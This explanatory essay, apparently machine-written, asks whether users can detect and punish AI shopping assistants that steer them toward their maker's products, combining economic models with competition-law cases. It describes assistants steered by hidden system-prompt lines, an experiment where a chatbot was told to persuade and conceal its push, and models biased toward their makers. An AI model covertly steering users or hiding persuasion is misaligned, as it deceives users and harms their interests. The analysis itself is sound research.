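# Can users detect self-preferencing by AI assistants and discipline it by switching?

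## What self-preferencing by an assistant is, and what it takes for switching to stop it

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that advises a user or acts for them, for example by comparing suitcases, choosing a hotel or placing an order. People usually call it an agent once it acts as well as advises. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for such agents, according to *AI agents*, an opinion published in July 2026 by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Some companies that make assistants also sell goods. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace, sells its own products there and offers a shopping assistant called Rufus. Such a company's assistant will often have to choose between its maker's product and somebody else's.

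Self-preferencing means treating the maker's own products (affiliated products) better than comparable products of others. The practice is older than the internet, since supermarkets have always had to decide how much shelf space to give their own labels (CERRE, 2022). The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids designated large platforms to rank their own services "more favourably" than similar services of a third party (EUR-Lex). In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google under that rule over its search engine (Copenhagen Economics, *Self-preferencing in digital markets*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in the trade-press guide *Explaining self-preferencing*, describes the underlying problem as one company being both referee and player.

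If users could see when an assistant favours its owner's products and switch to another assistant, they might not need a law against it. Whether that works depends on what they would have to see.

### Telling self-preferencing from its neighbours

Suppose an assistant recommends its maker's suitcase. The recommendation by itself does not reveal the reason for it, and several reasons are possible.

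The maker's suitcase may be the best one for this buyer. Recommending it is then honest integration, which can be hard to tell from favouritism. Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, reproduces an Amazon results page for "usb c stick" on which Amazon's own offer comes first and is the most expensive of the three shown. Buyers may value Amazon's delivery enough to want that stick despite the higher price, so Haupt would let ownership affect the ranking only through a sound prediction of what buyers will choose. The ICLE, an American law and economics centre, also notes that integration can raise quality and lower transaction costs. But Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement?*, reads the EU's top court as holding that a dominant firm's conduct can be abusive even when it improves the product.

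Paid promotion differs from self-preferencing because a sponsored product belongs to an outside seller, who pays the assistant's maker for promotion or sales. The maker's motive is much the same in both cases, since it earns more from one choice than from another, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Paid promotion leaves contracts and invoices, and the maker can label the product as an advertisement, whereas a maker can favour its own shop without signing a contract.

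Bias can also be accidental, picked up in training without anyone wanting it. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models real search results for shopping, hotels and academic papers, and compared items that met the same requirements at the same position in the list. Every model favoured some sites over others. All 12 preferred items from Walmart, while only two preferred items from Target, a similar general retailer. This preference was strong enough to outweigh quality. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, the agents that picked exactly one of the two took the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2%.

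Some cases are borderline. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The biases across the study were often small, and the prompts did not ask for them. If a bias like Claude's affected product advice, it would still count as self-preferencing, because the definition depends on how the assistant treats the products, not on anyone's motive. A bias toward Walmart would count only if the assistant's maker had a stake in Walmart.

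### Where steering can enter a single request

Steering means moving a user's choice toward an affiliated or sponsored product through ranking, wording, omission or defaults. Suppose an assistant's maker also runs an online shop with its own luggage brand, and a user types, "Find me a cabin suitcase under €120 that will survive weekly flights, and order it."

Some of the steering may have happened months earlier, in training. Song and colleagues showed one way this can come about. They trained models on pairs of better and worse items, and when one site supplied the better item more often, the models learned to prefer the site itself. A maker whose training examples come largely from its own shop could produce the same result without meaning to. OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists among the inputs to its product results the answers that the model generates before it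 looks at any new search results. What a model absorbed in training can therefore reach the shortlist directly. (OpenAI's account is useful as a map of the places where a maker could steer. It is not evidence that OpenAI does.)

Makers can also cause self-preferencing through hidden instructions. They commonly place a block of text, the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types, and the user does not see it. With one line in it, a maker could instruct the suitcase assistant to favour the house brand. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions with sponsored products. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When the chatbot only placed sponsored titles first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it was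 instructed to persuade, 61.2% chose one. Even a line about the model's identity might matter. Across 72 experiments, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity the researchers had assigned to them, true or false. Here "self-preference" means a model's preference for itself, so the finding is not direct evidence about suitcase recommendations.

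The assistant then chooses which shops to search. It may query its maker's shop and two others, or only its maker's shop. Haupt places this kind of favouritism in the agent's plan, which includes which merchants it considers, which pages it opens, what it summarises and what it adds to the cart. If the search leaves out some suitcases, nothing in the answer shows the user that they are missing. Data feeds also affect which products the assistant can find. ChatGPT already draws on the catalogue of Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, while merchants elsewhere can apply to supply their own feed.

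Ranking is the familiar form of self-preferencing, because search engines and marketplaces do it in plain view. A user who sees five suitcases can still scroll down to the fifth. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that order alone may affect choices less than people fear. With plain placement in the chat, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly more than the 22.4% who did so with a conventional search page.

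The assistant can do more with wording. It can call one suitcase "a solid budget option" and the other "built for frequent flyers" without stating anything false. ChatGPT writes some of its own product labels, such as "Budget-friendly", and OpenAI warns that these are not guarantees. In an experiment with 265 shoppers, Zac and Gal told a customised version of ChatGPT to push people toward more expensive clothes, and found that its language became slightly more positive and emotional. The experiment involved no affiliated brand, so it did not test self-preferencing directly.

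The last case is the default seller. Six shops may sell the same suitcase, and an agent that places the order has to pick one. OpenAI says that it ranks merchants on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item or is its main seller, and that the first price a user sees may not be the lowest. When OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee and said that the fee did not affect the results, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). It has since changed course, announcing in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants could use their own checkouts. An assistant maker with its own shop would have a stronger reason to send the sale there, and a user who has delegated the whole errand may have no list of sellers to look at.

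### What buyers can learn, and what keeps them where they are

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. Buyers learn the quality of an experience good by using it. The suitcase is an experience good, because after three months of weekly flights the owner knows how well the wheels hold up. Buyers can't judge the quality of a credence good even afterwards. For example, a customer may never learn whether a repair was necessary.

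Steered advice can turn an experience good into something close to a credence good. The owner learns how good their suitcase is by using it. To know whether the assistant served them badly, they would also need to know how well the suitcase they didn't buy would have held up. They will eventually notice if the assistant picked a bad suitcase, but they may never notice if it picked a decent one that was €20 too expensive.

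Switching costs are the time, money or data that a user loses by changing provider. With assistants, the main one is probably the loss of the assistant's memory of the user. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that stored user histories make answers more personal but also make moving to another agent costly and difficult.

Inattention is a separate obstacle that easier switching does not remove, because an inattentive user never considers changing, even when they would benefit. UKRN (2018), the network of British sector regulators, divides a change of provider into engaging, assessing and acting, and inattentive customers drop out before assessing anything.

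Multi-homing means using several competing assistants side by side. It lets users compare assistants and take their shopping questions elsewhere without closing an account. Under the DMA, when the Commission judges whether users are locked in to a platform, it may consider switching costs and behavioural bias that make people less able to switch or multi-home.

### From noticing to leaving

For switching to discipline an assistant's maker, a user must complete several steps, and can drop out at any of them. The OECD describes the approach of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in which consumers access information, assess it and act on it. For an assistant that steers users, it helps to divide these steps a little further.

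Users have to notice self-preferencing before they can switch in response to it. Full detection means realising that steering occurred and identifying which product it favoured. In the e-book experiment, 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot actively pushed sponsored titles, and 14.6% did when it was also instructed to hide the push. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) adds that finer personalisation could make steering even less visible, since each user would see a different answer.

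For switching to stop self-preferencing, users have to blame the assistant for bad recommendations. A disappointed luggage buyer may instead blame the brand, the courier or their own vague request. Users can also always attribute a bad recommendation to an innocent mistake, because assistants do make them; OpenAI tells shoppers that ChatGPT can misread what they want. Users who assume a mistake may rephrase the question instead of switching.

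The user has to know of a better assistant. Three companies hold most of the market, so there are few alternatives, and a rival may have the same fault. Song and colleagues found that models largely preferred the same sites. A second assistant could therefore expose favouritism toward the first one's maker but still repeat a bias that both picked up in training.

And the user has to leave, or at least take the shopping elsewhere. At this point switching costs and plain habit do their work.

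### When steering pays

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is a standard economics source for the idea that the threat of losing customers can keep a seller honest. Klein and Leffler found that repeat purchases can enforce a promise that no court enforces when the present value of the future profits a firm would lose by cheating exceeds what it would gain. Honest firms must therefore earn a margin, because otherwise they would lose no profit when customers left.

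For assistants, the same comparison fits on one line. Steering pays when

G > L × V

where G is the yearly gain per user from steering, V is the yearly value to the maker of keeping a user, and L is the share of users who leave in a year because of the steering, over and above those who would have left anyway. L is itself a product:

L = P(notices) × P(blames the assistant) × P(knows of a better one) × P(leaves)

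Each probability applies only to users who got through the previous step. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later paper in the tradition of Klein and Leffler, gives theoretical support for treating L as a matter of chance. It argues that a firm may maintain quality even if buyers only sometimes notice flaws, because it does not want to lose the buyers who would notice them on a given visit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a maker earns €50 a year from each user (V) and could earn €4 more by steering purchases to its own shop (G). Steering is unprofitable if the maker loses more than 8% of its users over it, since 8% of €50 is €4. Suppose 15% of users notice the steering in a year, 60% of those blame the assistant, 50% of those know of a better one, and 30% of those leave. The share of users lost (L) is then 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 1.35%. The maker loses about €0.68 per user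 and gains €4, so it steers.

The table shows what happens if a single step becomes perfect while the others stay as they were.

| Step raised to 100% | Invented starting value | New L | Yearly loss per user (L × V) | Does steering still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 15% | 9.0% | €4.50 | No |
| Blames the assistant | 60% | 2.25% | €1.13 | Yes |
| Knows of a better one | 50% | 2.7% | €1.35 | Yes |
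| Leaves | 30% | 4.5% | €2.25 | Yes |

Noticing matters most in this example because it is the least likely step. The probabilities multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles L, but the lowest has the most room to rise. It also limits how many users can reach the later steps. If fewer than 8% of users noticed the steering, it would be profitable even if everyone who noticed left the same day. With other numbers, leaving could be the least likely step, and making steering more visible would then achieve little.

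The result depends on the assumptions. A user who leaves for good costs the provider more than one year's revenue. If they would have stayed four years, the loss per departure is €200 instead of €50, and the expected loss rises to €2.70, still less than the €4 gain. At eight years, the expected loss is €5.40 and steering is no longer profitable. Frequent shopping can also raise the expected loss. If users had an independent 15% chance of noticing at each purchase, about 80% would notice within ten purchases, and the one-year loss would be €3.61, just short of the gain. That independence is doubtful where advice works like a credence good, since a tenth purchase may reveal no more than the first did. Multi-homing makes a rival easier to find and move to, but it can also reduce the loss per departure, since a user may move only their shopping and keep paying for everything else.

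Disagreements about self-preferencing by assistants are mostly about the size of L and what to do if it is small. One position is that competition restrains assistants, because a maker that steers users risks losing customers worth far more to it than the extra sales. Another is that competition does not stop hidden steering, because users cannot react to an option they never saw, and many who suspect steering will not switch. A third is that outside checks and legal duties are needed. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), for example, proposes a legal duty for conversational assistants to act in the user's best interest.

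## The case that competition restrains assistants

People who trust competition to restrain assistants usually think it's enough for a few users to check the recommendations, because those users will tell others and leaving is easy. The argument predates chatbots; Google spent years making it about its search engine.

### "Only a click away"

Google's slogan was that competition is "only a click away". Someone who dislikes Google's results can open Bing in the same browser within seconds, for free, whereas someone who dislikes the only petrol station in a village has to drive to the next village. If Google filled its first page with its own inferior services, users would go elsewhere and advertisers would follow them. Google therefore has to rank results well to keep its audience, and a regulator who tells it how to rank them can only interfere.

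Susan Creighton, a lawyer who had represented Google, put the case to the US Senate in *Testimony of Susan A. Creighton*. She called Google's conduct "pro-competitive" and said that search should continue to develop without government intervention. The best-known scholarly defence is *What Does the Chicago School Teach About Internet Search*, by Robert Bork and Gregory Sidak. Bork was a former federal judge and a leading figure in the Chicago School, which judges antitrust cases by their effect on consumers rather than competitors. He and Sidak observed that the complaints about Google came mainly from its competitors, such as Microsoft, Yelp and TripAdvisor, and wrote that the claims "contradict real-world experiences in search". Google commissioned their report, according to the press release *Bork and Sidak Joint Statement on Google Antitrust Claims* (2012). The funding is a reason to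 look for independent support, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Geoffrey Manne, who founded the ICLE, and William Rinehart similarly objected that Google's critics defined its market too narrowly and undervalued innovative product design. Market definition matters here because a person who wants a suitcase can skip search engines and go straight to a shop's website. The US Federal Trade Commission closed its own inquiry into Google's search practices in 2013.

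Users have switched search engines before. Vaheesan (2026) is a critic of Google, and his employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs against it. Yet *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* describes how Google entered a market full of search engines, including AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, and captured it by making a superior tool.

Later events are harder to reconcile with the slogan. Google's share of the US search market rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The same court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021. It is hard to see why it would have paid so much to be the default if users could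 switch to a rival with just one click.

Google's defenders reply that people stayed because Google was better. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Apple has to choose what is best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google." A high market share is consistent with that explanation, but also with many users never thinking about switching. The case also concerned how people reach a search engine, not how Google ranks its own services once they are there.

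### Why assistants may suit the argument better

Search had one strong product for more than a decade, whereas assistants have several. In 2025 the District Court found the generative AI market "highly competitive". New entrants such as Grok and DeepSeek had climbed into the top ten models within months, and capital was plentiful. Sissie Hsiao of Google testified that no model gained a significant lead, because another company would soon release a slightly better one. Google's witnesses had an obvious interest in describing the market as competitive, but an OpenAI executive agreed that it was very competitive. If the best assistants are about equally good, a user who leaves one over a bad suitcase recommendation gives up little in quality.

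Usage was much less even than quality. OpenAI put its share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, with Gemini at 7% and Claude at 3%. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with just over 200 million for Meta AI and 140 million for the Gemini app. The court's finding was therefore about how hard companies were competing, not how evenly users were divided among them. A dominant assistant with close rivals may still behave well if its maker believes users would switch.

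Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, is also easy. A user can type the suitcase request into two assistants and compare the answers in a minute. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai offers models from several companies in one place, and Motorola had arranged to offer both Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot on its phones. A different answer from the second assistant doesn't prove that the first is biased, since the first might be right, but it gives the user a reason to look more closely.

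The last advantage is that an assistant maker's business depends mostly on trust. People use the same assistant for work, health, money and travel, and if they catch it favoring its maker's interests when it recommends luggage, they may start to doubt its other advice. The maker would then risk everything it earns from the user (V in the earlier inequality) for a gain from shopping alone (G). OpenAI said in 2025 that merchants' fees did not affect its product results, which at least shows that it thought shoppers would care.

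The threat of losing users restrains an assistant's maker most when those users are subscribers. A subscriber who pays €20 a month brings in €240 a year whether or not they buy anything through the assistant. From free users, a maker may earn money mainly through advertising and sales. The court found that most of Perplexity's users were on its free version, which earned some revenue from advertisements below the answers. Google wanted to send commercial questions from Gemini to its search engine, where it could show ads. If most of a user's value to the maker comes from steering, the threat of losing that user does much less to prevent it.

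### How a few careful users can protect the rest

Most people don't compare suitcases across three assistants before buying one. Economists have long argued that they may not need to. If enough other people do (the "informed minority"), sellers have to treat all buyers well, including those who don't compare.

Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz formalized the idea in *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977). In their model, all shops sell the same product, but some shoppers can easily find out what each shop charges, while others find this hard. The informed shoppers go to the cheapest shops, and the rest pick a shop at random, so an expensive shop sells only to uninformed shoppers who happen to pick it. The more informed shoppers there are, the fewer expensive shops can survive on those sales. Uninformed shoppers are then more likely to pick a cheap shop, even though they haven't compared prices.

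In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that the legal test should be whether enough buyers compare offers to make sellers compete for them, rather than whether the individual consumer is well informed, as lawyers had tended to ask. When a seller cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones, it has to give both the same terms.

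Applied to assistants, the argument goes like this:

1. Some users check recommendations, and they leave if they find steering.
2. The maker doesn't know who they are, so it has to steer everyone or no one.
3. If it steers everyone, it earns more from the careless users but loses the careful ones.
4. If it would lose more than it gains, it steers no one, and the careless users get honest advice too.

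Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are careful and would notice steering and leave. As in the earlier example, each user is worth €50 a year to the maker, and steering brings in another €4 a year from each user who stays. If the maker steers, it gains €4 from each of the other 900 users, or €3,600, and loses €50 from each of the 100 who leave, or €5,000. It would lose €1,400 overall, so it gives honest advice to all 1,000 users, including the 900 who would never have noticed steering.

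With only 50 careful users, the maker does steer, because it gains €3,800 from the 950 who stay and loses €2,500 from those who leave. The break-even point is about 74 careful users, or 7.4%. This is slightly lower than the 8% in the earlier example because here the maker earns nothing from steering the users who leave. Careful users may also be worth more than average, for example because they shop more or pay for a subscription. If each were worth €100 a year, about 39 in every 1,000 would be enough to protect the rest.

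An assistant's maker could escape this discipline by giving careful users honest answers and steering only the others toward its own products.

Even without personalisation, careful users will see less reason to spend time checking an assistant that keeps proving honest, and some will stop. Once enough have stopped, steering becomes profitable again. A market may therefore settle with some steering and some checking, much as bargains and rip-offs can coexist in Salop and Stiglitz's model.

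A careful user can find out in a few minutes that the same suitcase costs €20 less in another shop, so the informed minority should be quite effective at deterring assistants from steering users to a more expensive seller. It should be less effective when the assistant picks one decent suitcase over another, because even for a careful user, such advice is close to a credence good.

### Repeat custom and the risk of exposure

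The informed-minority argument relies on individual users leaving one by one. Makers also have to worry about everyone hearing the news at once.

Klein and Leffler's condition, that future profits must exceed the gain from cheating, is easier to meet when customers come back often. A souvenir shop beside a motorway can overcharge tourists it will never see again, whereas an assistant's maker hopes to keep the same users for years. Steering them to its own products earns it a little extra on each purchase, but exposure could cost it years of income from users who had never noticed the steering themselves.

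On the same numbers, if an average user stays for four years, that user is worth €200. If a newspaper shows convincingly that the assistant favours its maker's shop and 20% of all users leave, the maker loses €40 per user, counting those who stay. A year of steering gains it €4 per user. Steering therefore loses money on average if the chance of exposure is more than 10% each year, even if no ordinary user could ever detect it.

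The result depends heavily on how many users leave after a scandal. If only 5% leave, exposure costs €10 per user, and steering is unprofitable only if the yearly chance of exposure is above 40%.

Self-preferencing may be more likely to be exposed in assistants than in many other products. A journalist or a rival can open an account and ask for suitcase recommendations a thousand times, without needing access to the maker's warehouses or contracts. If the steering comes from a hidden instruction, somebody at the company had to write it, and that person can leak it. A maker with millions of users would also repeat the steering millions of times, which creates more chances to catch it.

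One screenshot of an assistant recommending its maker's suitcase is weak evidence of favouritism, because the suitcase may be good and another user may get a different answer. Showing favouritism requires repeated requests and comparable products from other sellers. If the steering is slight, or entered through training data, the maker can plausibly call it a mistake and promise to fix it. The risk to a maker's reputation should therefore deter crude favouritism more than small, deniable favouritism.

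### What the 2025 Google ruling left to competition

A US court has already relied partly on competition from AI in deciding how strictly to treat a dominant company. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist in search, and he chose the remedies in September 2025. Chatbots had become popular in the meantime. No witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Apple executive Eddy Cue also testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

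The Justice Department and a large group of states wanted Mehta to ban Google from paying for default positions. He accepted that a ban could open the market but declined to impose one for now, mainly because browser developers, phone makers and carriers depended on the money, and consumers might suffer if those companies lost it. He also said that leaving the payments in place was "more palatable" than it would have been a year earlier, because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could challenge search. He saw strong reasons "to allow market forces to do the work".

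One piece of evidence Mehta cited suggests that users may not discipline companies by switching. The *Allcott Study* modelled what would happen if Bing became the default in desktop browsers, and predicted a large loss to consumers because "permanently inattentive users" would stay with Bing even if they strongly preferred Google. Mehta used this as a reason not to disturb the defaults. But people who will not switch to a search engine they strongly prefer are unlikely to leave an assistant over a slightly biased suitcase recommendation.

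Mehta also refused to ban what the plaintiffs called self-preferencing, meaning Google's promotion of its own search and AI products on Android phones and in Chrome, for example by making Gemini the browser's main agent. He said he had never found such conduct illegal in this case and that the proof was thin. He added that a ban would "hobble" Google when all its rivals did the same. Meta distributes its AI through WhatsApp and Instagram, and xAI distributes Grok through X. None of this concerned an assistant recommending its maker's goods to a shopper. Mehta found that people did not yet commonly use chatbots for shopping questions, although he expected that to change. The ruling therefore supports the claim that assistants have strong rivals, but it is not evidence that users would notice steering.

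Mehta relied only partly on the market. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered in December, bars Google from paying phone makers or carriers on the condition that they refuse a rival's search engine or AI product. It also limits Google's default deals, including those for its AI products, to one year at a time. Google must share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta explained in the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he included AI products because they had become a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines and were increasingly part of search itself.

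Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban, or something milder, if his remedies did not substantially restore competition. One milder option would let Google pay for distribution but not for being the default, though he said he lacked the evidence to judge it. The judgment lasts six years from early February 2026, unless the court extends it or ends it early, and the plaintiffs may inspect Google's records to decide whether the judgment needs changing. Vaheesan thinks the judgment is far too mild. He notes that a second judge, in a separate case about advertising technology, also found that Google had broken the law but declined to break up the company.

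Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. The government wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding and bar Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole finding overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

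### What has to be true

Competition can restrain an assistant only if somebody catches it steering users toward its own company's products. A few careful users, a journalist or a rival company could be enough, even if most buyers never notice the steering themselves, as long as other people hear the findings and believe them.

Bork and Sidak were suspicious of complaints about Google because competitors made them, and competitors do have a motive to exaggerate. But if ordinary users can't see steering, rivals have both the skill and the incentive to find it, and the argument that competition restrains assistants then depends on people taking rivals' findings seriously. Rivals could help by publishing tests that others can repeat, so that nobody has to trust their motives.

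Users then have to act on what they learn. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which used sponsored products, 14.6% of participants reported bias even when the chatbot was told to hide it. That is roughly twice the 7.4% of careful users needed in the example above. If those reports reflect real detection, and if real users are as alert as participants in an experiment, about half of the people who noticed would have to leave. Subscriber retention figures can help settle whether that many would.

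Users also need a better assistant to switch to. If every large maker steers users toward its own products, defenders of competition would say there is an opening for a company that sells only honest advice. But that company would have to persuade users that its advice was more honest, and they would find this as hard to check as the steering itself.

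## The case that hidden steering survives competition

Economists studied steered advice long before AI assistants existed, mostly among doctors and mechanics, who diagnose a problem and then sell the treatment or repair. In theory, competition can keep such experts honest, but only under demanding conditions, and some of these fail when buyers never see the option they would have preferred.

### What keeps a mechanic honest

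Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods in 1973, with repairs as a typical example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, brought the theory together in one model. In their example, a car has either a minor or a major fault, and only the mechanic can tell which. An expensive repair fixes either fault, while a cheap one fixes only the minor fault. If the mechanic does the cheap repair on a major fault, the car still won't run, so the driver knows something is wrong. In every other case the driver is satisfied, even after paying for an expensive repair when a cheap one would have fixed the car.

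There is some evidence that experts exploit this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. (Doctors may also be healthier or warier of surgery, so cheating need not explain the whole gap.)

In the model, posted prices can keep a mechanic honest. Suppose the cheap repair costs the garage €50 and the expensive one €300. If the garage charges €80 and €330, it makes €30 either way and gains nothing by lying. If it charges €80 and €450, it makes €150 on the expensive repair and will tell every customer they need it. Customers who know the garage's costs can work this out beforehand and choose a garage with equal margins, so nobody has to catch a mechanic in a lie.

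Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that markets solve the problem if the first two assumptions below hold, along with at least one of the other two.

| Assumption | What it means for a garage | Does it hold for a shopping assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | Customers are all alike, so the garage can't single out one type | No, the assistant may know a great deal about each user |
| Commitment | Whoever diagnoses the fault also does the repair | Usually not, since a second opinion takes a minute, but yes if an agent has already placed the order |
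| Verifiability | Customers can tell which repair they got | Yes, the suitcase arrives with a brand on it |
| Liability | The garage can't get away with a repair too cheap to work | Partly, since a buyer can return a broken suitcase but not a decent one that cost €20 too much |

An assistant does fairly well on this list. The commitment condition fails, but this does little harm, because Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that identical customers who can verify what they got are treated honestly even when they are free to shop around. But the model also assumes that customers know what each repair costs the garage, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". A user who sees two suitcases at €110 each can't see that the assistant's maker earns €25 on one and €3 on the other. If the assistant leaves out the second suitcase, the user doesn't even know there was a margin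 to compare. Honest treatment in the garage depends entirely on what customers infer from prices, and the assistant's user can't make that inference.

Defenders of competition can reply that liability disciplines sellers where switching doesn't. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* tested the theory in an experimental market and found that liability mattered a great deal. Competition lowered prices, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. That supports liability more than competition. The liability in these markets also covers treatment that fails to solve the buyer's problem, whereas a steered buyer usually gets a suitcase that works and would have to prove that the assistant should have recommended a different one.

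### When the assistant's maker owns one of the suitcases

A shopping assistant chooses among sellers, one of which may belong to its maker. De Cornière and Taylor (2019) analysed this case in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* and expected virtual assistants to make it more common. In their model, two sellers compete. Some buyers can judge the offers themselves, and the rest rely on an intermediary that knows which seller suits each of them better. Nobody pays the intermediary, but it gains from steering buyers to seller 1 because the same company owns both.

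Seller 1's share of all buyers is

D₁ = 1/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2t + μb

where u₁ and u₂ are the value that each seller offers, t measures how much buyers mind a product that doesn't quite suit them, μ is the share of buyers who rely on the intermediary, and b is the share of those buyers whom it wrongly sends to seller 1. Without steering, b is zero and the better offer attracts more buyers. With steering, seller 1 gains an extra μb, made up of the people who were closest to indifferent and therefore easiest to move.

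In an example with invented numbers, both suitcases cost €70 to make, the sellers compete only on price, and t is €30. Without steering, each suitcase sells for €100 and each seller gets half the buyers. Now suppose that 80% of buyers rely on the assistant, and that it wrongly sends a quarter of them to its maker's suitcase. The sellers then adjust their prices.

| | Without steering | With steering |
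|---|---|---|
| Price of the maker's suitcase | €100 | €104 |
| Price of the rival's suitcase | €100 | €96 |
| Maker's profit per 100 buyers | €1,500 | €1,927 |
| Rival's profit per 100 buyers | €1,500 | €1,127 |

The maker raises its price because the assistant keeps sending it buyers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The rival cuts its price to compete for the remaining buyers. Counting both price and how well the suitcase suits them, buyers who rely on the assistant are about €1.34 worse off on average, while those who judge for themselves are about €0.53 better off. Many of the second group gain by buying the rival's cheaper suitcase.

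The rival can't profitably pay the maker to stop steering, because steering costs the rival €373 per 100 buyers and earns the maker €427. De Cornière and Taylor show that the maker generally gains more than the rival loses in their model, because steering moves the market closer to monopoly and so raises the sellers' combined profit.

Steering doesn't always hurt users. When sellers compete mainly on price, as with suitcases, they earn more from each customer by offering a worse deal. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict", and under it steering always leaves buyers worse off overall. Free services funded by advertising, such as maps, compete mainly on quality, and a better service can also earn more per user, which they call "congruence". Steering then gives the favoured service a bigger audience and more reason to improve. Users can end up better off if improving quality costs little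 and they don't much mind which service they get. An assistant that favours its maker's maps may therefore do no harm, even if favouring its maker's suitcases does.

How much the intermediary steers users depends on what they believe about its advice. If they think the advice is unbiased, it sends every user who relies on it to its own product. If they know exactly how biased it is and the sellers compete on price, it has to steer less, but it doesn't stop, because slightly biased advice is still better than none. In the suitcase example, well-informed users would keep following the assistant until it misdirected about a third of them. De Cornière and Taylor note that the same analysis can describe the long run, when users have learned from the intermediary's reputation what to expect. Even a perfectly accurate reputation would then reduce self-preferencing but not end it.

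They also point out that Google serves many markets and owns a seller in only a few of them, so a user may sensibly follow its advice despite knowing that it is occasionally biased. Similarly, someone who uses an assistant all day for work, recipes and travel may not give it up just because its advice on luggage can't be trusted. The breadth that defenders of competition treat as a restraint can therefore also protect the maker, since a user who leaves loses everything else the assistant does well.

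*Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, by Decarolis and Li, finds that a dominant platform can profit from favouring its own add-on service even when a rival's is better, as long as its own isn't so bad that too many sellers leave. The Chicago School, by contrast, argued that dominant firms usually have little reason to exclude more efficient rivals. Decarolis and Li's model covers services that sellers buy, such as storage or payments, on a platform with no competitor in its main market. It therefore shows that a company can have a motive to push an inferior product, but is only weak evidence about assistants that have competitors.

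With sponsored products, outside sellers pay for the recommendation. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study sellers who compete this way for an adviser's favour, as in retail finance and health care. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani concludes that competition through commissions "adds efficiency" when advisers also care about their reputation. This defence doesn't carry over easily to self-preferencing, because in de Cornière and Taylor's model an outside seller can't profitably outbid the assistant maker's own shop.

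### What a second assistant changes

In De Cornière and Taylor's model, buyers can reject the advice, but they can't ask a different intermediary. Hagiu and Jullien have studied the case where they can.

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) begins with a single intermediary that decides how often to divert people from what they came for, as supermarkets do when they put bread and milk at the back of the shop. The basic trade-off in the model is that more diversion earns more from each visit but makes fewer people want to visit.

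*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that competition between two platforms can reduce or increase diversion, depending on how similar they are. If users see the platforms as close substitutes, even a little diversion drives many users away, so both divert less than a monopolist would. If users have moderately strong preferences between them, both may divert more than a monopolist, because competition makes new users harder to win and it can be more profitable to increase diversion of the users who come anyway. If the platforms are so different that they hardly compete, each behaves like a monopolist.

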